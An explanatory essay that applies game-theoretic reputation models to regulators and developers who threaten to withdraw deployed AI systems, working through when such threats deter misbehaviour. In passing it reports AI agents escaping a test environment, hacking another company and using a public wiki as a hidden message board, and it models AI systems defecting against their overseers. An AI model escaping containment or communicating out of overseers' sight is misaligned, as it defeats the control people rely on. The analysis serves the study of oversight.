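# Building a reputation for resolve by withdrawing deployed AI systems

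## What does it mean for an overseer to build a reputation by withdrawing AI systems?

The overseer of a deployed AI system is the party, usually the developer or a government regulator, that can withdraw it, meaning take it out of use temporarily or permanently. The overseer can threaten to withdraw the system if the system or its maker breaks the rules. But a withdrawal also hurts the overseer and everyone who relies on the system, so after a breach the overseer may find it less harmful to put up with the misbehaviour. A system or company that foresees this has little reason to obey.

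One proposed remedy is for the overseer to build a reputation by withdrawing systems early, at a loss, while people can still do without them fairly easily. The makers of later, more valuable systems, and perhaps the systems themselves, would then expect punishment and not test the threat. The idea comes from economists who tried in the early 1980s to explain why a dominant firm might fight new competitors at a loss.

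The remedy would work only if a withdrawal showed that the overseer is tough, and an overseer may pull a system for other reasons. Even a withdrawal that does show toughness may show only that the overseer will accept small losses, while withdrawing the later systems would mean large ones. The intended audience also has to notice the withdrawal and stand to lose something from another one.

### A threat the overseer would rather not carry out

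A game with one round and two players is enough to show the difficulty. The challenger is the AI system or company deciding whether to break the rules, and it moves first. It can comply or defect, where defecting means breaking the overseer's rules because it expects to gain. After a defection, the overseer either tolerates it or withdraws the system. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, used payoffs of this form for a monopolist facing a new competitor. Setting their two free parameters to 2 and ½, and changing the labels, gives:

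| What happens | Challenger's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger complies | 0 | 2 |
| Challenger defects, overseer tolerates it | ½ | 0 |
| Challenger defects, overseer withdraws the system | −½ | −1 |

We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. Once the challenger has defected, the overseer can no longer get 2 and must choose between 0 and −1, so it tolerates the defection and gets 0. The challenger can work this out in advance, so it defects, because defecting gives it ½ and complying gives it 0. The overseer ends up with 0, although it would have received 2 if the challenger had believed a threat.

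There is a second stable outcome, at least in theory. If the challenger firmly expected a withdrawal, it would comply, and the overseer would lose nothing by making the threat because it would never have to carry it out. Neither side could then do better by changing only its own plan, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson find it the less plausible of the two because it depends on the challenger expecting the overseer to do something it would not want to do if the challenger went ahead. A threat is credible if the party making it would prefer to carry it out once the other side had gone ahead, and the overseer's threat in the table is not credible. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) makes the same criticism of older theories of how big firms keep rivals out, because a rival that entered the market anyway would find the big firm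 unwilling to fight.

The challenger can be better off complying even if it is not certain of punishment. If it thinks the probability of a withdrawal is *q*, defecting is worth ½ − *q* on average, so it complies once *q* is above ½. In general, it complies when *q* exceeds *g* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is what it gains from an unpunished defection and *l* is what it loses from a punished one.

Some threats of withdrawal are credible without a reputation. The overseer's payoff of −1 combines the harm that withdrawal stops and the service it cuts off. If the system is doing serious damage, or a good substitute is available, withdrawing can be better than tolerating the misbehaviour even in a single round. The overseer needs a reputation only when the system, misbehaviour included, is worth more to it running than switched off.

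### Why dependence makes the problem worse

As reliance on AI grows, more systems end up in that position. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' legal obligations to regulate AI, warns that once AI is part of power grids, communication networks and the financial system, shutting it down may be impossible without disrupting civilisation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a smaller hypothetical case in which a defence ministry hands its supply logistics to an AI system. Over six months, the supply chain shifts around the system's decisions until officials can hardly override it without disrupting operations. That disruption is an obstacle even if the off switch works. In the game, the overseer's payoff from withdrawal falls from −1 to −5 or −50, while the payoff from tolerating a defection stays at 0.

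Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between humans and AI. The model includes what each side loses if bargaining fails. The human loss is measured as a fraction of pre-AI welfare, and the AI's loss as a fraction of what it could produce at full productivity with all resources. Mohseni assumes that the human loss grows with AI capability and that the AI's relative loss shrinks. The paper acknowledges that the model does not derive these assumptions.

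If both hold, the human loss makes the threat of withdrawal harder to believe, and the AI's shrinking loss makes the punishment milder. For example, if the loss from withdrawal for the challenger in the table fell from ½ to 0.1, the chance of withdrawal needed to deter it would rise from one half to five sixths.

Users can bring the disruption from a withdrawal back down, though. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (roughly, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), advised software teams to build their products so that they can switch models by changing the configuration, and to rehearse falling back to a second supplier or a self-hosted model. If enough customers did this, a withdrawal would be less disruptive and the threat of one more believable, without the overseer having punished anyone.

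### Who threatens whom

A developer can act on its own systems directly. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that OpenAI sent to two members of Congress on 2 September 2026, after one of its agents had escaped a test environment in July and breached another company. Under OpenAI's procedure at the time, automated alerts paged staff, who paused the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. The company ultimately aimed to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

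This kind of automation affects credibility because the procedure runs without anyone comparing the payoffs of 0 and −1. It helps only to the extent that the company would find the procedure hard to turn off. Pausing one agent's activity also costs much less than withdrawing a product with paying customers.

A regulator has to work through the developer. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 11 September, after a run of incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted by Cornelißen).

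The Commission has milder options than withdrawal. Its first formal requests to providers, which Mätzler dates to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, asked only for information. Before requesting any measure under Article 93, it may open a dialogue with the provider and make commitments the provider offers there legally binding. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine is probably more credible than the threat of a recall, because a fine leaves users with their system and the Commission therefore gives up much less by imposing one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* places restriction, withdrawal and recall at the extreme end of the measures available.

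These threats have two possible audiences, the AI systems and the companies that make them, and a single incident can involve both. Cornelißen recounts how OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the agents' use of the wiki for weeks before the public confirmation, and the Commission would not say when it had received the company's incident report. If the report was late, people at the company delayed it, so a regulator could deter future late reports even if no AI system ever reasoned about the regulator.

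The same holds for much of what the systems themselves do. A company that expects to lose a market over its agents' behaviour has reason to test them harder, monitor them more closely and train them differently. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reports that the Commission held discussions with OpenAI and with Anthropic, another US developer, after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Companies are also much like the firms in the original economic models, because they follow the news, have revenue to lose, and in most cases expect to still be in business for the next round.

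Deterring an AI system directly requires more. The system would need some information about past withdrawals, and it would have to act as if it had a goal that a withdrawal would set back. It would not need feelings about being switched off. Mohseni treats an AI system's preferences as a summary of what the system reliably does, without making claims about its inner states, and deterrence requires only preferences in this sense. It is also unclear how many of the 2026 incidents were defections in the strict sense, since an agent can break out of a test environment without expecting a gain that a threat could outweigh.

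Withdrawals can change the population of AI systems without deterring any of them. In one part of Mohseni's model, variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, and aligned systems stay common only while misaligned variants reliably suffer losses, such as retirement by the developer. Retirement removes the offenders, so it would work even if the remaining systems had no record of what happened. A reputation, by contrast, has to change what the remaining systems or their makers expect.

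### Which removals count

The AI Act defines "withdrawal" differently from everyday usage. Under the European Commission's *Article 3* definitions, it means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. To "recall" a system is to get it back from those who deploy it, take it out of service or disable it. Removing a system that people already use, which is the ordinary sense of withdrawal, is thus closer to the Act's recall.

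A withdrawal can be temporary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced on 12 June that the company had to disable two models for all customers. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin returning on 1 July.

Several other decisions look like withdrawal from outside but require the overseer to give up different things. In a rollback, the developer replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. Users keep most of what they had, so the developer usually gives up less than in a full withdrawal. In a routine retirement, the developer removes an old model once its successor is ready, and would do so whether or not the old model had ever misbehaved. Deciding not to release a system can cost a developer a lot of expected revenue, but it doesn't show whether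 the developer would cut off people who already rely on a system, because nobody yet depends on an unreleased one.

### What an observer learns from one withdrawal

The costs matter because an observer has to infer the overseer's preferences from its acts. A resolute overseer prefers punishing a defection to tolerating it even when it has no future to protect. An irresolute one would then rather tolerate it, like the overseer in the table. Kreps and Wilson's tough monopolist has the reverse ranking, with 0 for fighting and −1 for giving way. Challengers cannot see which kind they face. The overseer's reputation is the probability that observers give to its being resolute, based on what it has done so far. (Milgrom and Roberts define the term more broadly, as others' beliefs about a player's unknown characteristics, which they use to predict what it will do.)

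Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising such a probability. The observer starts with a prior, the probability before seeing the act, and ends with a posterior, the probability after seeing it. Suppose the prior is 10%, and picture 100 overseers, 10 of them resolute, each facing a defection. All 10 resolute overseers withdraw their systems. So do 30 of the 90 irresolute ones, because they would like to look tough. Anyone who sees a withdrawal is looking at one of these 40 overseers, and 10 of the 40 are resolute, so the posterior is 25%. Anyone who sees an overseer tolerate the defection is looking at one of the other 60, all irresolute, and the posterior is zero. As a formula, with prior *p* and a chance *w* that an irresolute overseer withdraws, the posterior after a withdrawal is

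*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *w*).

The posterior depends heavily on *w*. If only 10 of the 90 irresolute overseers had withdrawn, it would be 50%. If all 100 overseers would have removed the system anyway, as with a routine retirement, the observer learns nothing and the posterior stays at 10%.

Suppose one last challenger, with the payoffs in the table, has seen all this. An irresolute overseer will tolerate its defection because there are no later challengers to deter, so the chance of punishment equals the posterior probability that the overseer is resolute. At 25% the challenger still defects, at 50% it is indifferent, and above 50% it does not defect.

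This is the sense in which Kreps and Wilson call the immediate cost of fighting a worthwhile investment. In the table, withdrawing instead of tolerating lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and the overseer gains 2 each time a later challenger complies instead of defecting without punishment, so deterring one such challenger would make up for the loss. This assumes that challengers start out unsure whether the overseer is resolute. A challenger that is already certain the overseer is irresolute will not change its mind, however many systems the overseer withdraws.

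## How can punishing at a loss deter later challengers?

Whether withdrawing an AI system at a loss is worthwhile depends on how later challengers reason about it. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten argued that punishing at a loss is never worthwhile when players reason perfectly and know each other's payoffs. Four years later, Kreps and Wilson and Milgrom and Roberts replied that a very small doubt about the punisher's motives restores deterrence, though under conditions that an overseer of AI systems may not meet.

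### Selten's chain store

*The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells Selten's story of a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local trader might open a competing shop. The traders decide one after another, and everyone sees what happened before. If a trader opens a shop, the chain can share the market or start a price war. The chain earns 5 in a town without a competitor, 2 where it shares and 0 in a price war. A trader earns 1 by staying out, 2 if the chain shares and 0 in a price war.

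Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few traders. Trockel imagines that it fights the first seven and that the next nine stay out as a result. The chain then earns 45 from those nine towns alone, more than the 40 it would have earned by sharing peacefully in all 20.

Selten's argument against this plan works backward from the last town, and it carries over directly to AI. Suppose one overseer deals with a series of *N* systems, each of which gets one chance to defect and can see the whole record. The payoffs are those of the earlier table with the two free parameters put back, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

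| What happens | System's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| System complies | 0 | *a* |
| System defects, overseer tolerates it | *b* | 0 |
| System defects, overseer withdraws it | *b* − 1 | −1 |

The last system is in the same position as the challenger in the one-round game, so it defects and the overseer tolerates the defection. The overseer would withdraw the second-to-last system only to deter the last one, but the last one will defect whatever happens. The second-to-last system therefore defects too, and the overseer again tolerates it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system, so all *N* systems defect and the overseer withdraws none of them.

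No amount of contrary evidence changes this conclusion. Milgrom and Roberts point out that even if a chain had fought every earlier rival, the next one would still expect it to share. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what entrant 101 out of 1,000 should do if the first 100 entered and the chain fought them all. By then the prediction has failed 100 times in a row, which is why economists call Selten's result a paradox.

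One reply is that nobody knows which AI system will be the last. Milgrom and Roberts work out what happens if the series never ends. Deterrence can then work as long as the overseer cares enough about the future. The overseer withdraws after every defection because, if it ever let one pass, every later system would defect. But it is equally stable for every system to defect and for the overseer to tolerate them all, and there are uncountably many other stable patterns. An endless series therefore makes deterrence possible but gives little reason to expect it.

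### What a small doubt changes

Kreps and Wilson kept the last round and dropped the assumption that challengers know the overseer's payoffs. Challengers start with a prior δ that the overseer is resolute, and they revise it as they watch. It is easiest to number the systems backward, so that a system with *n* to go is followed by *n* − 1 others. If the overseer's current reputation is *p*, the solution is:

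- A resolute overseer withdraws after every defection.
- A system with *n* to go complies if *p* is above *b*ⁿ and defects if *p* is below it. If *p* equals *b*ⁿ exactly, it complies with probability 1/*a*.
- An irresolute overseer tolerates a defection by the last system. Before that, it withdraws for certain if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. If *p* is lower, it withdraws with probability (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)*p* / ((1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹).
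- Compliance leaves the reputation where it was. A tolerated defection reduces it to zero for good. A withdrawal raises it to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, or leaves it unchanged if it was already higher.

Only one withdrawal probability works. An irresolute overseer will randomise only if withdrawing and tolerating are worth the same to it. Tolerating is worth 0 from then on, because it reveals that the overseer is irresolute and Selten's argument then applies. Withdrawing brings an immediate loss of 1, so the next system must comply with probability 1/*a* to give the overseer an expected gain of 1. That system will randomise only if the overseer's reputation equals the threshold, *b*ⁿ⁻¹. A withdrawal must therefore raise the reputation to exactly that value, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability in the list.

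Counting both resolute and irresolute overseers, a defecting system faces withdrawal with probability *p* / *b*ⁿ⁻¹ (or 1, if the reputation is already above *b*ⁿ⁻¹). A system complies when this probability exceeds *b*, which means when *p* exceeds *b*ⁿ. If *b* = ½, the last system complies when the overseer's reputation is above one half, and the system before it complies when the reputation is above one quarter. When ten systems remain, counting itself, the threshold is less than one in a thousand.

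### Ten systems

Kreps and Wilson trace the game with δ = 0.1 and *b* = ½. With ten systems, and *a* = 2 as before, it goes like this:

| System | To go (*n*) | Reputation needed (*b*ⁿ) | Actual reputation | Chance of withdrawal if it defects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 100% | Complies |
| 6th | 5 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 100% | Complies |
| 7th | 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 80% | Complies |
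| 8th | 3 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 40% | Defects |
| 9th, if the 8th was withdrawn | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | Indifferent |
| 10th, if the 8th and 9th were both withdrawn | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | Indifferent |

The first seven systems comply. The eighth defects because the chance of withdrawal is only 40%, which is too low to deter it. The 10% of overseers who are resolute would withdraw it, and so would a third of the other 90%. If the overseer tolerates the defection, the ninth and tenth systems also defect, and the overseer tolerates those defections too. If the overseer withdraws the eighth system, its reputation rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the ninth system complies half the time.

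An irresolute overseer earns 14 on average over the whole series, all of it from the first seven systems, because it averages 0 on the last three. If the systems had known for certain that it was irresolute, it would have earned 0.

The first seven systems comply because of the prior, without having seen a single withdrawal, and the overseer's reputation is still 0.10 after the seventh. An early withdrawal wouldn't have raised it. If the first system had defected by mistake, for example, both kinds of overseer would have withdrawn it, so anyone watching would have learned nothing. Tolerating the defection would have destroyed the overseer's reputation.

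This fits awkwardly with the proposal to build a reputation through early withdrawals. Early in this game, a withdrawal preserves a reputation that the overseer already has. The model also doesn't let the overseer withdraw a system that complied, which it might do to look tough.

### When the overseer needs a demonstration

Demonstrations matter when the prior, δ, is too low to deter even the first system, which happens when δ is below *b* raised to the power *N*. With *b* = ½, a prior of one in ten leaves the last three systems undeterred at the outset, one in a thousand leaves the last nine, and one in ten thousand leaves the last 13. These numbers don't depend on the length of the series, so a longer series only adds compliant systems at the beginning. With a prior of one in a thousand, a series of 100 systems would start with 91 that comply.

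Now suppose there are ten systems and the prior probability that the overseer is resolute is one in ten thousand. The first system defects. An irresolute overseer withdraws it with a probability of about 5%, and if it does, its reputation for resolve rises from 0.01% to 0.2%. The second system, which would otherwise have been certain to defect, is then indifferent between defecting and not. In the other 95% of cases, the irresolute overseer tolerates the first defection, and the remaining nine systems defect too.

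So a withdrawal can be very informative here. But an irresolute overseer gains nothing from it on average, because its expected payoff over the ten rounds is 0, the same as if it never punished anyone. If demonstrations were profitable for irresolute overseers, all of them would demonstrate, and observers would learn nothing from a withdrawal. A resolute overseer is better placed, because it withdraws every time and its reputation rises with each withdrawal.

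The severity of the punishment also matters. In the earlier example of a milder punishment, where the challenger loses only 0.1 from withdrawal, *b* is 5/6. The first of ten systems would then comply only if the overseer's reputation were above 16%. A prior of 10%, which deterred seven systems when *b* was ½, would deter none.

### Patience and repeated challengers

Kreps and Wilson also consider an overseer that values future rounds less than the present one, multiplying later payoffs by a discount factor *d* for each round of delay. If *d* is above 1/*a*, the solution stays the same except for the probabilities with which indifferent systems comply. If *d* is below 1/(*a* + 1), an irresolute overseer gives way at the first defection, and systems comply only if the prior alone is above *b*. Between these two values the game is more complicated near the end, but early systems in a long series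 still comply.

The lower limit exists because a withdrawal can at most make every later system comply forever, which is worth *ad* / (1 − *d*) today. That exceeds the loss of 1 from withdrawing only if *d* is above 1/(*a* + 1), or one third when *a* = 2.

The relevant delay is the time between one challenge and the next. If new systems arrive every few months, *d* is probably close to 1 for a stable company or agency, but it can be much lower for the person who makes the decision. For example, an appointed official who has a one-in-four chance of still being in the job at the next challenge, and who doesn't care about successors, has a *d* of at most 0.25 and would give way.

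The Kreps–Wilson solution is the same whether the overseer faces *N* different challengers or the same one *N* times, so the model can describe a regulator dealing with successive AI systems from one company. The result relies on the overseer knowing the challenger's payoffs, and it changes if the challenger might also have a reputation for stubbornness to protect.

### Overseers with different costs

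Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by assuming that challengers have a different kind of doubt about the established firm. In their model, punishing always costs the firm more than tolerating within a single round. Only the firm knows how much more, and the difference can take any value in a range. Challengers also see a small chance that the firm follows a fixed rule of always punishing, and another small chance that it follows a rule of never punishing.

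Because costs vary continuously, nobody has to randomise. The firm punishes if its cost is below a cut-off, which is higher when more challengers remain because the firm then has more to protect. An observer who sees a punishment learns that the firm's cost is below the cut-off or that the firm always punishes regardless of cost. An overseer that withdraws a system early in the series therefore reveals less about its costs than one that withdraws a system near the end, when only overseers with low costs would still do so.

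Even with an endless series ahead, there is a limit to what an overseer would pay. Count one system's compliance as worth 1, and let *s* be the share of challengers that would defect even if they were certain of punishment. Milgrom and Roberts's condition then says that an overseer may punish to protect its reputation only if each punishment costs it less than

*d*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *s*)).

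With *d* = 0.9 and no stubborn challengers, the limit is 9. If one challenger in five is stubborn, it drops to about 2.6, because the overseer has to keep taking losses on punishments that deter nobody. The loss of 50 in the earlier example of dependence is 25 times the value of one compliant system, far more than this overseer would accept if every withdrawal caused a loss that large.

The value of a reputation rises with the number of challengers still to come and with the discount factor, since both let the overseer use it more. Milgrom and Roberts expect this to hold in other models too. They also calculate how often challengers would test an overseer that always punishes. Suppose that even the most tempted challenger defects only if it thinks the chance of punishment is below one quarter. If challengers initially think there is about a one in a thousand chance that the overseer follows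 a rule of always punishing, at most four will ever defect. The maximum is nine at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion. The only effect of the possibility that the overseer never punishes is to encourage some challenger to test it early.

Milgrom and Roberts also show that an overseer can deter a challenger that knows it would rather not punish, as long as later challengers are watching and may not know this. In their example, an established firm faces two challengers in turn. The first knows that the firm would rather not fight. The second may or may not know this, and the firm can't tell which. Fighting the first challenger costs the firm 0.2. If the second challenger is unsure, seeing the fight keeps it unsure and it stays out, which is worth 1 to the firm. If it already knows, it enters anyway. If the two cases are equally likely, fighting gains the firm 0.3 on average, so the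 firm would fight, and the first challenger stays out. Similarly, a developer with good contacts at a regulator might be certain that the regulator hates recalls and still comply, because the regulator may order one to deter other developers, who are less certain.

### A floor under the patient overseer's payoff

Both 1982 models assume one particular doubt and solve the game exactly. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a more general result. It concerns the single action that a long-lived player would most like to commit to, which in this game is withdrawing after every defection. If challengers give any positive probability to a type that always acts this way, the player's average payoff exceeds a floor in every Nash equilibrium. As *d* approaches 1, the floor approaches the payoff from a binding commitment, which here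 is *a* per round.

The proof assumes that an irresolute overseer imitates the type that always withdraws, and it doesn't require solving for anyone's strategy. A system defects only if it puts the chance of withdrawal at *b* or less. When the overseer then withdraws it, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that the overseer is the always-withdraw type by at least 1/*b*. Since a probability can't exceed 1, at most log δ / log *b* systems can defect, where δ is the prior probability of that type, and the rest comply. With *b* = ½, the limit is 3 defections if δ is 0.1 and 13 if δ is one in ten thousand.

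Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, derives a minimum payoff from this count by assuming the worst case, in which all *K* defections come first. Here the overseer then averages at least *d*ᴷ*a* − (1 − *d*ᴷ) per round. With *a* = 2 and *d* = 0.99, this guaranteed minimum is 1.91 out of a possible 2 after three defections, and 1.63 after 13. If *d* is 0.9, the minimum with 13 defections is negative, which is less than the overseer could get by tolerating everything.

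Levine and Fudenberg caution that when players don't move at the same time, an observer may be unable to tell two plans apart. For example, a system that complies never finds out whether the overseer would have withdrawn it. This does little harm here because the overseer wanted compliance, but it means later systems learn nothing about the overseer from a long period without challenges.

The floor applies to payoffs, so it doesn't imply that a patient overseer punishes every time. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, study a version in which both sides move at once and acting tough lowers the established firm's payoff even when nobody challenges it. If challengers need a 50% chance of punishment to stay out, and this loss is a fifth of what an unchallenged round is worth, a very patient firm may act tough as little as 44% of the time in some equilibria. They also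 find that the firm fights more often as entry becomes more attractive, until the gain is so large that challengers would enter even if they were sure of a fight. The firm then stops fighting altogether. Similarly, no reputation can deter an AI system or company that would gain from a challenge even if the system were withdrawn.

Several of the result's other requirements are doubtful for AI. One is that the series lasts long enough for the overseer to recover its early losses. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that a player's action can end for good, for instance when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank defending it. The expected number of rounds may then be smaller than the number of early defections the overseer must endure. If each of 13 early defections carried a 10% risk of bankrupting the developer or stripping the regulator of its powers,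 the overseer would survive all of them only about a quarter of the time.

The original theorem also assumes that each challenger cares about only one round and sees everything that happened in earlier rounds. The second assumption seems to matter less. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2022) proves that, for a certain class of payoffs, a patient player can still secure roughly the commitment payoff when challengers see only how often it took each action in recent rounds, even if they see only the last round.

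Challengers that plan ahead are a bigger problem, and large AI companies surely plan ahead. Wolitzky explains that such a challenger may worry that the overseer will change its behaviour as soon as the challenger gives in, and no record of past punishments can rule this out. There is an exception when the punishment already holds the challenger to the worst payoff that the overseer can force on it. The withdrawal game qualifies, since a system facing certain withdrawal can always comply and get 0. But the exception assumes that the overseer is far more patient than the challenger, and it isn't obvious that this is true of a regulator facing a company that expects to be in business for decades.

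Wolitzky also covers the case in which observers see the overseer's actions imperfectly, for example because they can't always tell a punishment from an outage. An irresolute overseer will then sometimes let defections pass, and over a very long series observers learn that it is irresolute. Turnover prevents this, because the overseer never completely loses its reputation if there is always a small chance that resolute new leaders have taken over.

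### An overseer that punishes at any price

All of these results depend on observers assigning some probability, however small, to the overseer being of a kind that always punishes. In the Kreps–Wilson game, if this probability δ is above zero, the irresolute overseer's average payoff per round approaches *a* as the series gets longer. If δ is zero, the average payoff is 0, as Selten argued.

The belief also has to concern a rather extreme overseer, one for which punishing is the best choice over the whole series, whatever the others do. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) note in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that preferring to punish in each single round isn't enough. Kreps and Wilson give an example in which even a resolute overseer tolerates a defection. There are two systems, *b* is ½ and the prior is two thirds. When the first system defects, the overseer tolerates it because the second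 system would take a withdrawal as a sign of weakness and defect, but would comply after tolerance. The overseer accepts a loss of 1 now to gain *a* in the next round. Kreps and Wilson dismiss this equilibrium because its beliefs are implausible, which seems right for a chain store. It is a bit less far-fetched for AI, where an outsider might read a sudden withdrawal as panic.

There is reason to think some overseers would always punish. Milgrom and Roberts mention that a firm may have bound itself in advance, may be playing a larger game that outsiders can't see, or may consist of many people whose joint decisions don't maximise anything. AI developers and regulators fit these descriptions at least as well as chain stores do. For example, a statute could require withdrawal, or the overseer could automate it.

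It is much harder to believe that anyone would withdraw the systems that matter most. If the last few in the series run power grids or hospitals, observers may give that possibility no weight at all. Those systems then defect whatever the overseer's record, so the overseer has no reason to protect its reputation for their sake, and the series effectively ends before they arrive. The reputation protects the overseer only against early systems it could have done without, not against the critical ones it was meant for. In the ten-system example, if nobody would ever withdraw the last four, the game is the same as one with six systems, and only the first three comply instead of the first seven.

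Trockel argues that deterrence doesn't require doubts about the overseer's payoffs. In his version, the chain decides how it would respond before it learns whether the trader has entered. Fighting is then part of a second equilibrium, and a trader who has watched seven fights can reasonably conclude that the chain is playing that one. The trader still believes the chain is rational and is unsure only about its plan. This works for an overseer that nobody believes to be resolute, but the equilibrium in which everyone defects also remains, and only the record of past fights makes the fighting equilibrium more plausible.

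Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that an analyst could get almost any outcome from such a game by choosing the right small doubt. Wolitzky cites a later theorem that largely confirms this for games between long-lived players. Levine and Fudenberg's result is more robust because it holds however many other theories challengers have about the overseer, as long as one of their theories is that it always punishes. We can't tell from game theory whether anyone entertains that theory about a given developer or regulator.

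Overseers can influence this belief without withdrawing anything. Kreps and Wilson observe that an established firm's preparations, such as spare capacity, need only make fighting possible, and perhaps make rivals think it more likely to be profitable. A developer could keep an older model ready to take over its customers' traffic and let outsiders watch it practice the switch. If that raised δ from 0.1 to 0.3 in the ten-system example, the eighth and ninth systems would comply as well.

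## What makes a withdrawal a convincing signal of resolve?

How much a withdrawal proves depends on how likely an irresolute overseer would have been to make the same one in the same circumstances. Call this chance *m*, for mimicry. It takes the place of *w* in the earlier formula and differs from one withdrawal to the next:

posterior = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

With a prior of 0.1, the overseer's reputation stays at 0.10 if *m* is 1, rises to 0.18 if *m* is 0.5, and rises to 0.53 if *m* is 0.1. *m* has to be below 1/9 to deter a last challenger that complies only when punishment is more likely than not.

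The formula assumes that a resolute overseer would certainly have made the withdrawal. If it might not have, what matters is the chance that an irresolute overseer would have done so divided by the chance that a resolute one would. For example, if half of resolute overseers and one in 20 irresolute ones would make a withdrawal, it is as informative as one with an *m* of 0.1.

### Withdrawals that an irresolute overseer would make anyway

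Anything that reduces what an irresolute overseer loses by withdrawing a system pushes *m* toward 1. After a rollback, users keep most of the service. If a replacement is already on sale, customers can move to it and the developer keeps most of their money. An old model also occupies chips that could run a newer one, so a developer short of computing capacity may even gain by removing it. And an overseer that expects to restore the system within days gives up only a few days of revenue.

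In other circumstances, tolerating the defection would harm the overseer. When the public is outraged, an overseer may lose more customers or political support by keeping the system than by removing it. A developer under a legal order faces penalties if it refuses. So when Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026 after a US government directive, observers learned little about Anthropic's own resolve and more about the government.

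Observers rarely know the developer's motive for certain, and even mild suspicion makes a withdrawal much less convincing. A withdrawal with an *m* of 0.1 would raise a reputation from 0.10 to 0.53. If observers see a 10% chance that the developer was about to retire the system anyway, *m* becomes 0.19 and the reputation rises only to 0.37. If they see a 50% chance, it rises only to 0.17.

But a challenger cares more about whether it will be punished than about why. An overseer that withdraws systems only under public pressure can still deter defections, but only those that would cause an outcry.

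### What a reversal does to a reputation

The overseer can also undo a withdrawal, and customers who lost a service will press it to do so. Suppose 100 of 1,000 overseers are resolute. All 100 withdraw a system, and so do 450 of the other 900, so withdrawing raises an overseer's reputation, the probability that it is resolute, from 0.10 to 100/550, or about 0.18. Under pressure, 10 of the resolute overseers and 360 of the irresolute ones then restore the system. The reputation of an overseer that restores it falls to 10/370, or about 0.03, while the reputation of one that holds out rises to 90/180, or 0.50. In this example, observers learn more from whether the overseer restores the system than from the withdrawal itself.

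In the chain-store solution, a firm that gives way once loses its reputation permanently, but Kreps and Wilson concede that this assumption is somewhat arbitrary. In another equilibrium of the same game, a firm that gives way and later fights regains just enough reputation to leave the next challenger undecided. So the theory leaves open whether an overseer who has tolerated a defection could repair the damage by being tough later.

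Restoring a system is consistent with resolve if the overseer announced at the start that it would return once an outside tester had confirmed a fix, and the tester has now done so. Observers should worry more if the overseer drops the condition or loosens it while customers are complaining.

### The more a reputation is worth, the harder it is to prove

Overseers presumably most want to look tough when many valuable systems are still to come. The central difficulty with building a reputation on purpose is that an irresolute overseer wants this too, and the more it stands to gain, the more willing it is to accept the losses from a withdrawal.

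Suppose, as a simple model, that irresolute overseers' immediate losses from a withdrawal are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Being thought certainly resolute is worth *R*, and being thought 30% likely to be resolute is worth 30% of *R*. Observers initially give each overseer a 10% chance of being resolute. Resolute overseers always withdraw, so an overseer that doesn't withdraw reveals that it is irresolute. An irresolute overseer withdraws if the reputation it would gain is worth more than its immediate loss.

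| Value of a perfect reputation (*R*) | Irresolute overseers that withdraw (*m*) | Posterior after a withdrawal | All overseers that withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.64 | 16% |
| 10 | 28% | 0.28 | 35% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.10 | 100% |

Imitation partly limits itself by reducing the reward for withdrawing. When *R* is 10, every irresolute overseer would withdraw if observers took a withdrawal as proof of resolve. Because so many would do it, observers treat a withdrawal as weaker evidence, the reward falls to 2.8, and the only irresolute overseers who withdraw are those with costs below that. Once *R* reaches 100, even the reduced reward exceeds all of their costs.

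The last column is better for the overseer. When observers learn nothing from a withdrawal, the overseer is certain to punish a challenger that defects, as in the early rounds of the ten-system example. That certainty ends with the last system, or with one whose loss would outweigh the value of any reputation, because an irresolute overseer then has no reason to pretend to be resolute. The challenger has to rely on its estimate of the overseer's real preferences, which the earlier withdrawals did nothing to improve.

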